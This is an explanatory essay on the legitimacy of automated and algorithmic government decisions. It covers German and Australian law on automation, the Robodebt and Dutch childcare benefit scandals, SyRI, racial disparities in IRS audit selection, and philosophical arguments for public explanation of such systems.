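Simmons's followers will object that a vote binds only those who agreed to be bound by votes, and that claimants are usually a minority whom others can outvote. The better reply is that people who must live under common rules, and who disagree about them, have no fairer way to settle the matter than to give everyone an equal say, so the result can bind claimants who never consented. This holds only if the legislature really decided the matter, and a law allowing an agency to "use technology" leaves almost all of it undecided.

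*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) describes how strictly German constitutional law applies this requirement. A statute must explicitly delegate the power to interfere with freedom or property. The officials who exercise that power also need a personal link to the people, meaning that a government Parliament put in office must have consented to their appointment. A computer program has no such appointment, so it may make decisions only if a law authorizes it to and someone in the chain of appointment is accountable for the result.

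Germany's general rule for fully automated administrative decisions is section 35a of its administrative procedure act, added in 2017 as part of a wider reform of automated procedures. According to the text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an administrative act, such as a permit or a fee notice, entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "Beurteilungsspielraum", the latitude an authority sometimes has in applying a vague term. Section 35a therefore authorises no particular system, and the legislature must choose suitable decisions one field at a time, within the limits of EU data-protection law.

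Few decisions have qualified. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give two practical examples, broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration. They also describe a dispute over which decisions should qualify. Some legal terms, such as "prevailing public interest", give the authority no legal latitude because a court will fully review its interpretation, yet no simple program can apply them. Conversely, automation may be lawful where an official formally has discretion but has only one lawful option in the circumstances.

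The German rule was written for software that follows fixed steps, and most systems that German authorities use for decisions still work that way. A language model is different because it will readily produce an answer about the prevailing public interest. If a sector's law permitted a language model to decide, the ban on discretion might not prevent it from doing so.

Authorising a language model also differs from authorising a formula, because the legislature can read the formula. Engel and his colleagues gave four leading models three moral dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. All four were more willing than human participants to pull a lever that diverts a trolley towards one person. Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to push someone off a bridge or to let one patient die for five others, while the other three models were not. A benefits agency also makes moral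 trade-offs when it weighs one person's hardship against public spending. If models differ this much, whoever buys the software may decide a moral question that no legislature has voted on.

German tax and social law are looser. They allow full automation unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it, and this wording can allow more automation as the technology improves. Bavaria's digital act of 2022 drops the ban on automating discretionary decisions. Instead, it requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. They must also offer advice, information and hearings offline, with contact details that people can easily find.

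Ignoring section 35a has mild legal consequences. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars tend to regard an unauthorised automated act as unlawful but not void, so it stands unless someone challenges it. Even a challenge may fail, because German courts overlook some procedural errors that plainly did not affect the result. The fault is more serious if the decision required discretion, and may then make the decision void. For routine decisions, the law therefore comes close to the outcome theorist's view that the right answer matters more than who authorised it. Section 35a applies only to full automation, so an authority needs no such permission if an official confirms each result, however little the official checks.

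Austria may soon follow. Current law requires a human to approve written decisions, but a 2026 draft on the Austrian Parliament's website would authorise fully automated ones. Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026) shows that the government has since put the draft forward as a bill.

### When the law treats the computer's decision as an official's

Australia has no general statute on automation and authorises it in individual Acts. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises departments that want a bill drafted, requires express legislative authority for any system that makes an administrative decision under legislation. The bill should also nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. Drafters usually do this by providing that the computer's decision "is taken to be made by" that person,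 typically the minister or the head of the department. The note also allows the nominee to be a public body with its own legal personality, even though such a body is not a natural person.

Parliamentary committees generally expect the Act itself, not later regulations, to identify automated decisions, according to earlier drafting advice from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025). The Office also suggests that agencies consider not using computers to review other decisions. Whether computers may exercise discretion is a matter for scrutiny and legal advice, so the restriction is weaker than Germany's. A bill now before Parliament on the national disability scheme would let computers exercise discretion outright.

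A clause that attributes a computer's output to a nominated official is a fiction, because the official hasn't seen the file, but people can lose a lot without it. In a 2018 case, a taxpayer named Pintarich had received a letter, generated from a tax office template, that seemed to let him clear his debt without paying most of the interest. The Federal Court held by two judges to one that the tax office had made no such decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching it, so he still owed the interest. A clause attributing the output to an official would make it much harder for a government to disown what its software had sent people.

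The legal fiction that a computer's decisions are an official's own can't make anyone pay attention to them. When Robodebt began, Australian social security law already let the department's head arrange for computers to make decisions and treated those decisions as the head's own.

### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings each fortnight, and the law bases each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office's records show only what an employer paid over a longer period, usually a year. Compliance officers had long compared the two sets of records and investigated discrepancies.

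Under a savings measure in the 2015 budget, a computer took over most of this work. It spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year, and compared the result with what the person had reported. The department then wrote to people, telling them to go online and explain the difference, if necessary with payslips several years old. If someone didn't reply, or couldn't find the records, the system treated the average as their real income and raised a debt. The department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

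A hypothetical example shows the error. A woman earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit. Her benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $150 in a fortnight. She correctly reports no earnings, so she receives the full rate.

The tax office's total for her is 13 × $1,300, or $16,900, which averages $650 over 26 fortnights. The computer uses this average as her income for each fortnight on benefit. That is $500 over the threshold, so it calculates that the state overpaid her by $250 each time. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of $3,250, although she actually owes nothing.

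Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. For others, it can make the reduction in benefit too large or too small. If she had stayed on a benefit of at least $575 a fortnight all year, the correct reduction would have been $575 for each fortnight she worked, a total of $7,475, but averaging would have given only $6,500. The false debts fell on people who moved between benefit and work, a move that unemployment benefit is supposed to support.

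The scheme had no lawful basis. The Social Security Act tied entitlement to income in particular fortnights, so an average over a year could not establish that the department had overpaid anyone in any given fortnight. A person also owed money only if there was evidence of an overpayment, but the department treated her failure to produce payslips as that evidence.

In December 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and early in 2015 officials noted that the law might have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet omitted both points. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, set aside several debts because averaging had not proved that the money was owed. The department didn't appeal, and since the tribunal did not publish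 decisions at that level, other claimants had no way to learn his reasoning.

An outside law firm reached a similar view in August 2018, but the Department of Social Services left the firm's advice in draft. Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not support a debt. In November the government stopped relying on averages and consented to orders declaring Amato's debt unlawful, nearly five years after the first legal warning.

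When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it said the government had wrongly claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid $112 million in compensation. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, give a rounder figure of half a million people affected. They write that the scheme contributed to self-harm in some cases, and that correcting the injustice cost taxpayers about $2 billion.

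In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel" mechanism that was neither fair nor legal. It found that Cabinet had approved the scheme based on misleading information about whether it needed legislation. Evidence from the inquiry allowed the claimants' lawyers to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

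A general permission to automate did not prevent this. The law treated each computer decision as the department head's own, but the head had no power to invent a debt, so a computer decision could not lawfully create one either. An agency needs legal authority both for the rule it applies and for using a machine to apply it.

Parliament could have amended the Act to allow averaging. A vote would not have made the method more accurate, and on the mixed theories of legitimacy it might not have been enough to make the method legitimate. But by avoiding legislation, officials also avoided a public debate in which the government would have had to defend the method and a single senator could have found a case like the woman's with simple arithmetic.

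### The law Australia has yet to pass

The Royal Commission recommended "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate" (quoted in independent MP Kate Chaney's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, 2026) and a body to monitor automated decisions. The government accepted both recommendations but had carried out neither by September 2026, as Chaney complained in a speech covered by The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026).

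On 7 September, the Australian MP Kate Chaney introduced her Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as one standard for the whole federal government, with openness about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review. According to a machine-written summary in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, agencies would have to assess the risks before they automate, tell people about automated decisions, and explain those decisions. With some exceptions, they could not automate discretionary judgements. Systems would appear on a public register, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman could audit them.

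The bill would regulate automation that other Acts allow and prohibit automation that is unlawful, without giving any agency a new power to automate. The prohibition seems to add little, since Robodebt was already unlawful. The duty to assess risks in advance would probably matter more. In 2015, that duty might have required an official to write down the legal basis for income averaging and sign it.

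The bill's prospects are poor unless the government takes it up. It was introduced, with a second-reading speech, on 7 September 2026. OPAX lists it as before parliament as of that day and shows no later stage. The government has its own plan, and according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, it has told the Attorney-General to develop a framework.

### Whether people accept decisions by machine

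Legislatures can authorise systems that the public dislikes and fail to authorise ones it would welcome. Researchers therefore study perceived legitimacy directly, usually by describing a decision to people and varying who or what makes it.

In an early experiment, *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 participants about decisions made by EU politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by the two together. Participants separately rated citizens' influence over the decision, the quality of the process, and the results, a distinction political scientists make. They thought politicians alone gave citizens the most influence. They rated politicians working with AI no lower than politicians alone on process and results, but tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone.

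Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin, in *Governing Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), varied the importance of a public decision, the data behind it, the errors it produced and the oversight it received. Automation reduced perceived legitimacy more when the stakes were high. Human oversight restored some of it, especially for important decisions such as those about parole and healthcare, even when the system was likely to make significant errors. People also judged human decision-makers more harshly than algorithms for the same mistakes. The oversight result is troubling because it suggests that an agency can gain acceptance by adding an official who corrects nothing.

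Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested trust in algorithmic decisions using two cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than giving access to the algorithm did, but the effects differed between the two cases. All three experiments asked people to judge decisions that would not affect them.

For a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for faster welfare decisions by AI. People generally tolerated modest losses of accuracy in return for speed, but benefit claimants were less willing to accept AI. Those who had never claimed overestimated how readily claimants would make the trade, even when the researchers paid them for guessing correctly. A government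 that relied on a national average would therefore be relying mostly on the views of people whom the system would never assess.

The Australian evidence from 2026 is cruder. More than four in five of the people Chaney surveyed were uneasy about the government using computers to decide their cases, and nearly four in five wanted binding rules set by law. Her consultation drew on more than 760 of her constituents, and people who answer their member of parliament's questions about automation may care about it more than most.

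Engel describes a laboratory experiment that measured what people would pay for a say in where their tax went. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which would go to one of ten organisations. By default a random draw picked the recipient, but participants could pay for a system in which their votes counted. The more influence a system gave them, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most also believed, correctly, that other people would choose recipients they liked. Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants wanted a say mainly to get the result they preferred. If that is generally true, people might accept a machine that reliably gave them the results they wanted just as readily, even if it gave them no say.

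An outcome theorist could tolerate that, but Rubel and colleagues could not, because they distinguish acceptance from justification. Attitudes do matter on some theories, though. Rubel and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who thinks legitimacy must involve the attitudes of at least some citizens, because otherwise it could not settle a political dispute.

Acceptance is better evidence the closer it comes to passing Simmons's tests. It carries some weight when it comes from people who live under the system, know how it treats them, and could object without losing their income. The 381,000 Australians who paid Robodebt demands met few of these conditions. Many presumably paid because they assumed the government's computer had calculated the debt correctly, and an official counting payments in 2018 could have mistaken them for public acceptance.

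Claimants can't accept or reject a system they have never heard of, and most governments make it hard to find out whether one is in use. iTnews reports that Australia's information regulator looked at the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they automated decisions, and none had published a policy on how they did it.

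## Risk scores that choose whom to investigate for tax and benefit fraud

People are least likely to hear of an automated system when it makes no formal decision about them and only flags files for officials to open. Tax and benefit agencies have always had to choose whom to investigate because they can't investigate everybody. They used to rely on tip-offs, random draws and the hunches of experienced staff, and many now also rank people by risk score.

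### How a score selects people

An agency starts with its past investigations. For each one it knows what was on file beforehand, such as income, household members and changes of address, and what the investigators concluded. A model trained on these cases then gives every current claimant or taxpayer a score, and the agency sets a threshold. Investigators look into the people who score above it and don't contact the rest.

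The model can learn only from people whom officials chose to investigate. If they examined single mothers closely and shopkeepers hardly at all, the files will show more mistakes by single mothers than by shopkeepers, however many the shopkeepers actually made. Investigators who follow the scores will then find more mistakes among single mothers, and the next model will learn from those too.

Even an accurate model can flag mostly innocent people when fraud is rare. Suppose 100,000 people receive a benefit and 1 per cent of them are committing fraud. A model that catches 80 per cent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would flag 800 fraudsters and 4,950 innocent people.

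| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The model flags 80 per cent of fraudsters and 5 per cent of innocent people. Because there are 99 innocent people for every fraudster, 86 per cent of the people it flags are innocent. The guilty share is (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 14 per cent. If only 0.2 per cent of claimants were committing fraud, that share would fall to 3 per cent.

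The agency can raise the threshold. If a stricter setting caught half the fraudsters and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent people, investigators would open 1,490 files, 990 of them still on innocent people. The agency would also miss 500 fraudsters instead of 200. Whoever sets the threshold decides, for everyone on the benefit, how many innocent people the state may investigate to catch one more fraudster, and no calculation can settle that question.

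### Power without a decision

An investigation is a burden in itself. A claimant may have to find payslips from two years ago, explain a deposit from her sister, or let an inspector check who sleeps in her flat. Agencies often defend risk scores by pointing out that an official still has to find something wrong, but the claimant bears these burdens even if the official finds nothing.

She may also lose money before anyone has found a fault. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens to Americans who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment that low-paid workers receive through their tax return. About two-thirds of audits of EITC claimants take place before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has paid the refund, and the IRS holds the money until the audit ends. If a claimant doesn't answer the IRS's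 letter in time, the IRS will generally refuse the claim.

In Pettit's terms, these burdens penalize the choice to claim money that the law provides. Whoever picks the model's target, inputs and threshold largely determines who bears the penalty. If nobody outside the agency can check those settings, this power is uncontrolled, even if no official has yet refused a claim. De Zwart's complaint is broader, since he thinks prediction from past examples is itself a form of domination.

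People usually can't appeal against being selected for investigation. The law allows appeals against decisions, and it generally treats choosing a file as a step before the decision. An American taxpayer can appeal against what an audit finds, but generally not against the choice to audit her. If investigators clear her, she has no adverse decision to appeal, although she may be selected again next year because of the same score. By contrast, a defendant whose judge consults a risk score at sentencing at least gets a hearing.

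The score may also influence the decision that follows. Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Rule*, a collection of essays on Swedish public administration, that officials often find it hard to reject a machine's proposals. An investigator who opens a file marked "high risk" may be slow to believe an innocent explanation, although in the example above she should expect one six times out of seven.

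### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers most of the cost of childcare for poorer families. The tax authority pays it monthly in advance, using the parents' own estimates, and corrects the amount later, so many parents have to repay some of it without having done anything wrong. In 2013 journalists reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected Dutch benefits using false addresses, and politicians demanded tougher checks.

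That year the authority began using a risk classification model. The model scored new applications by comparing them with past examples of correct and incorrect ones, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. For several years one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials also searched for applicants by nationality when they suspected organised fraud. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that both practices were unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

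Parents could also come under suspicion without being selected by the model. A special team investigated whole childminding agencies, and when it suspected one, officials stopped payments to all the parents who used it. Many of the best-known victims came to the authority's attention this way, so the scandal is only partly evidence about risk scores.

Most of the harm came from how the authority treated parents after selecting them for investigation. Suppose a parent received €10,000 towards childcare costing €12,000 and had to pay the other €2,000 herself. If she could prove only €1,500 of that payment, the authority would demand back the whole €10,000. It interpreted the law as not allowing a partial benefit, and the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld this interpretation until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent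 or gross negligence, and then refused them a repayment plan.

Families who owed tens of thousands of euros lost homes, jobs and marriages. More than 2,000 children of affected parents went into care, although Statistics Netherlands found no sign that the scandal had made this more likely. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents. Her superiors set her advice aside.

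In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament for passing such harsh rules and the courts for upholding them. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, two months before an election that his party won.

Palmen is now the junior minister in charge of compensation. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and each receives at least €30,000. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a government progress letter, reports that officials have finished nearly all the individual assessments. Claims for further losses, such as damage to health, are moving much more slowly.

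Four in five parents take these claims to SGH, a foundation that works out the loss from the parent's own story, although the ministry's online desk can make an offer within a month. SGH completes about 300 cases a month but must complete at least 675 for everyone entitled to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some parents wait 180 days before it takes up their claim, according to a newspaper report cited by the opposition MP Moinat in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that by October the government expected to miss its target, and that Palmen told parliament a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

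The state has also compensated people who were not entitled to it. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people close to the assessments said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The ministry will not reclaim the money. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the real victims.

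The state's liability may still grow. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Three MPs have asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### A secret model in court

While the childcare scandal was still unfolding, a court ruled against another Dutch system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI let public bodies combine their records on work, benefits, tax, housing and debt. A risk model searched the combined data, usually for one neighbourhood at a time, and flagged people as worth investigating. Parliament had authorised this by statute, so SyRI had the legal basis that Robodebt lacked.

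A coalition of civil-society groups, the trade union FNV and two well-known writers sued the state over SyRI (*SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling*, by Privacy First, one of the claimants). The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

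The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight benefit fraud. But the government would not disclose how the model worked, and the judges were not persuaded that it had to keep this secret. Human Rights Watch (2020) explains that without this information, people under suspicion could hardly challenge the decision to investigate them.

Secrecy also prevented anyone from testing SyRI for discrimination. Public bodies used it in what they called problem neighbourhoods. This created a substantial risk of stigmatising people for their income or ethnicity, Nazir reports in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated, because it lacked the evidence to tell. The ruling ended SyRI but left public bodies free to score people under a law with better safeguards.

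### What American tax audits were looking for

Elzayn and colleagues had the access that SyRI's opponents lacked. Their team, which included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race or use it to select returns, but the team found that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

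The researchers didn't know anyone's race, so they calculated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and immediate neighbourhood. A person with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. The estimated audit rate for Black taxpayers is the sum of *b* × *Y* divided by the sum of *b*, where *b* is the probability and *Y* is 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other.

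This method understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than other people with the same names and neighbourhoods. The researchers therefore also measured how steeply the audit rate rises with *b*. That method overstates the gap if people with a high *b* face more audits whatever their race, for instance because they are poorer. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, in which people state their own race, and found that the first method understated the gap and the second overstated it. The true gap therefore probably lies between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which is large given that the IRS audits only 0.54 per cent of all returns.

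Much of the gap arises among people who claim the EITC. Black claimants underreported more tax on average, but they also faced more audits than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts. To find out why, the team used the results of nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which show errors even on returns that no model would have flagged. They simulated different ways of choosing which EITC claimants in this sample to audit, always selecting 1.45 per cent, the real audit rate for EITC claimants.

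| How the returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted underreporting of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The IRS's main program for selecting these claimants targeted people who had claimed too much in credits such as the EITC. A model built to predict overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the real disparity, while a model built to predict all unpaid tax reversed it. Better prediction alone would not have closed the gap, because even with perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits, the IRS would have audited 2.31 per cent of Black claimants and 1.23 per cent of others.

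The two targets pick out different kinds of misreporting. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer isn't entitled to claim. This error is more common on Black taxpayers' returns, which the researchers suggest is partly because the rules suit married couples better than other families. The largest sums of unpaid tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the EITC, and these people are disproportionately non-Black.

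The IRS has a financial reason to focus on overclaimed credits. Auditing an EITC return without much business income costs about $23 and is usually done by mail, while auditing one with substantial business income costs about $370. Looking for all unpaid tax would raise the cost of these audits nearly tenfold, but Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would be worth far more. The IRS chose to put overclaimed credits first without being told to by Congress, and the choice had large consequences for Black taxpayers. It was hard for outsiders to see because it was built into what a computer program was designed to detect.

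GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, found another weakness in how the IRS judged its own success. When a taxpayer didn't answer its letters, the IRS disallowed the claim and counted the audit as having found an error. IRS research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. The IRS uses past results in planning future audits, so it may have been learning to select people who don't answer letters. Some of the risk scores also differed by sex and had not changed since 2001.

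In a letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) accepted the main findings and said its own research supported them. It promised to audit far fewer tax credit claims by mail and changed how its scoring used information about where children live. Commissioner Werfel (2023) added in *Prepared Remarks* that the agency would not use estimates of race to select individuals for audit.

Audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claims fell from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 the next year, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned trials of two machine-learning models, including one for business expenses. However, it had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial disparity in audit rates. Halving the number of audits spares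 many people of every race, but Black claimants could still be audited at nearly three times the rate of other claimants.

The more expensive remedy has since become harder to afford. A later GAO report notes that Congress has cancelled or blocked about two-thirds of the extra $79.4 billion it gave the IRS in 2022. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS's use of AI has grown to hundreds of applications, and that the agency has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

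### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to find such problems before its system could harm anyone. Its welfare department wanted a model, Smart Check, to pick out social assistance applications that a caseworker should investigate. Guo and Geiger (2025) ask in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* why the city failed despite taking such care.

The designers left out sensitive characteristics such as nationality and gender. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a learned model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so staff could see what raised a score. It used 15 factors, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's summary. When early tests showed that it wrongly flagged migrants and men too often, the team gave some past cases more weight in training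 and others less, to even out the mistakes.

The city also consulted academics, outside advisers and a council of welfare recipients. According to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the recipients sharply criticised it. The city went ahead anyway, so the people whom the model would score were consulted but could not stop the project.

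In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on real applications. The bias returned, but this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. New applicants may have differed from the people in the old files, and a correction that balanced the old errors could then easily create new ones. The model was also no more effective than the caseworkers it was meant to help, and the city abandoned it late that year.

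A single pilot can't show that every such model will fail, since another city might have better records or caseworkers whom a model could more easily outperform. But Amsterdam ran the kind of test that the Dutch tax authority and the Australian welfare department should have run, and it accepted the result. It later gave the journalists several versions of the model and data from the pilot so they could check its account of the failure.

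### The case for scoring

Defenders of risk scores can say that the 4,950 innocent people in the earlier example are a weaker objection than they seem, because choosing claimants at random would be worse. If the agency picked 5,750 claimants at random, it would find about 58 fraudsters and investigate nearly 5,700 innocent people. To find 800 fraudsters, as the model did, it would have to investigate 80,000 claimants, 79,200 of them innocent. As long as the state checks for fraud at all, a good model greatly reduces the number of innocent people investigated for each fraudster found.

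Leaving the choice to officials has its own dangers. Dutch officials searched for applicants by nationality without a model, and a caseworker's suspicion leaves little record to examine later. With a score, researchers can test even the choice of what it predicts. Elzayn and colleagues, for example, estimated what would have happened if the IRS had looked for something else.

This second argument is sound only if someone independent can do the testing. The Dutch court could not examine SyRI. Elzayn and colleagues needed the IRS's cooperation and still could not publish the details of its selection methods. Agencies fear that if they disclosed how the scores work, fraudsters would learn to avoid the factors that raise them. That may justify hiding the exact weights from the public, but not from a court or an outside auditor. It also doesn't justify hiding what the model is built to predict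 or how many innocent people it flags.

Scoring can also concentrate the burden of investigation on the same people year after year. If an agency drew 5.75 per cent of claimants at random every year, about 45 per cent of them would face at least one investigation within ten years, and hardly anyone would face more than three. If it used a model instead, and people's circumstances stayed the same, the same 4,950 innocent people could be investigated every year while the other 94,050 never were. A person picked in a lottery can call it tough luck, in Pettit's sense. A woman whom officials have already cleared six times has good reason, when a seventh letter arrives, to think that the system is biased against people like her.

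An agency could reduce this harm by exempting people for some years after an investigation clears them, unless new evidence appears. It could also choose a fixed share of its cases at random. Random checks would find less fraud per case, but they would show how much fraud there is among people with low scores, which the agency cannot learn by investigating only high scorers. About 2 per cent of the IRS's audits for 2014 were random, and the study of racial disparity relied on them.

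## Reasons that the public can check

A woman whom investigators have cleared six times wants to know why the agency keeps selecting her for investigation. Her neighbours also have a claim to an explanation, because the agency acts in their name. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, treats their claim as more basic than hers. He argues that citizens must be able to find out whether they are governed legitimately, which he calls the publicity requirement. An agency that can't explain its systems doesn't meet this requirement.

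### From power to a duty to explain

Lazar's argument has four steps:

1. Good ends do not by themselves justify power over other people. Its holders must also use it in the right way and have the right to use it.
2. These two conditions hold only if the public can tell that they hold.
3. The public can tell only if the powerful can explain how they reach their decisions, including the part that software plays.
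4. The powerful therefore owe the public such explanations.

The first step rests on the claim that someone who can shape other people's options, when they can't shape his, limits their freedom and stands above them. Rules restore some balance. Officials use power in the right way if they stay within set limits, treat like cases alike and answer for their mistakes, and they have the right to use it if the public has authorised them. Lazar accepts that an overwhelmingly important goal can sometimes excuse officials who meet neither standard.

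The second step is more controversial. Voters can't punish officials for breaking rules if they can't see whether officials keep them. Lazar adds that authorisation works like consent. People give little real permission if they don't know what they are agreeing to, and they can't withdraw a permission they don't know about. He imagines a town that has a computer pick 1,000 residents at random as litter constables, tells only those residents, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter she didn't drop. The town did choose him, but he can't prove it, and Lazar doubts that his order gives her any reason to obey.

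Officials get their authority from the whole community, so they owe explanations mainly to the community, and not only to the person whose claim they refused. An agency therefore need not write an account of every case, but when asked, it must be able to explain its system well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge it. The explanation would need to cover which rules the software applies, what data it learned from, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed a result, and who made the choices built into it. If publishing the details would help people cheat, the agency can share them privately with the public's representatives.

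Some critics think a system's accuracy matters more than whether anyone can explain it. They point out that patients will take a drug that works even if nobody knows why. Lazar answers that trials have measured what the drug does, and that doctor and patient usually want the same thing. Fraud models have rarely been through such trials, and an American state that pays a penalty for overpaying claimants has somewhat different interests from theirs. If agencies tested their models on randomly chosen cases, part of Lazar's answer would no longer apply. He would still object to an unexplained system that passed the tests, just as he thinks people have good reason to overthrow a wise dictator.

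### Danaher's argument and its critics

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses that word for government in which algorithms structure and limit the part that people can play. He models his argument on one that David Estlund examined about rule by experts:

1. There are standards for judging the outcomes of public decisions, whatever procedure produced them.
2. Some people know better than others which outcomes meet those standards.
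3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority.
4. An elite of experts should therefore rule.

Estlund rejects the conclusion because a government's reasons must be ones that citizens can understand and accept, and the experts' reasons may not be. Danaher observes that software could take the experts' place. People would adopt it for its speed and accuracy, then find its reasons even harder to follow. He argues that people must be able to take part in and understand a procedure for it to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

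His example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. The workers know that the purpose is to save space, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher thinks that people need to understand more than this when the state uses force. People whom a tax system singles out are entitled to examine the factors it uses, not just to be told that it finds likely tax evaders.

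Danaher nevertheless doubts that governments should simply resist such systems. The systems may help to collect taxes that pay for public services, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that they could protect minorities from officials' prejudices. Danaher is hardly more hopeful about keeping the systems and helping people to cope with them. If only specialists can review an algorithm, the result is again rule by experts. Drugs or implants that sharpened people's minds would still leave them far from able to follow a model with billions of parts. Citizens who filmed officials would gain evidence but still not understand the systems.

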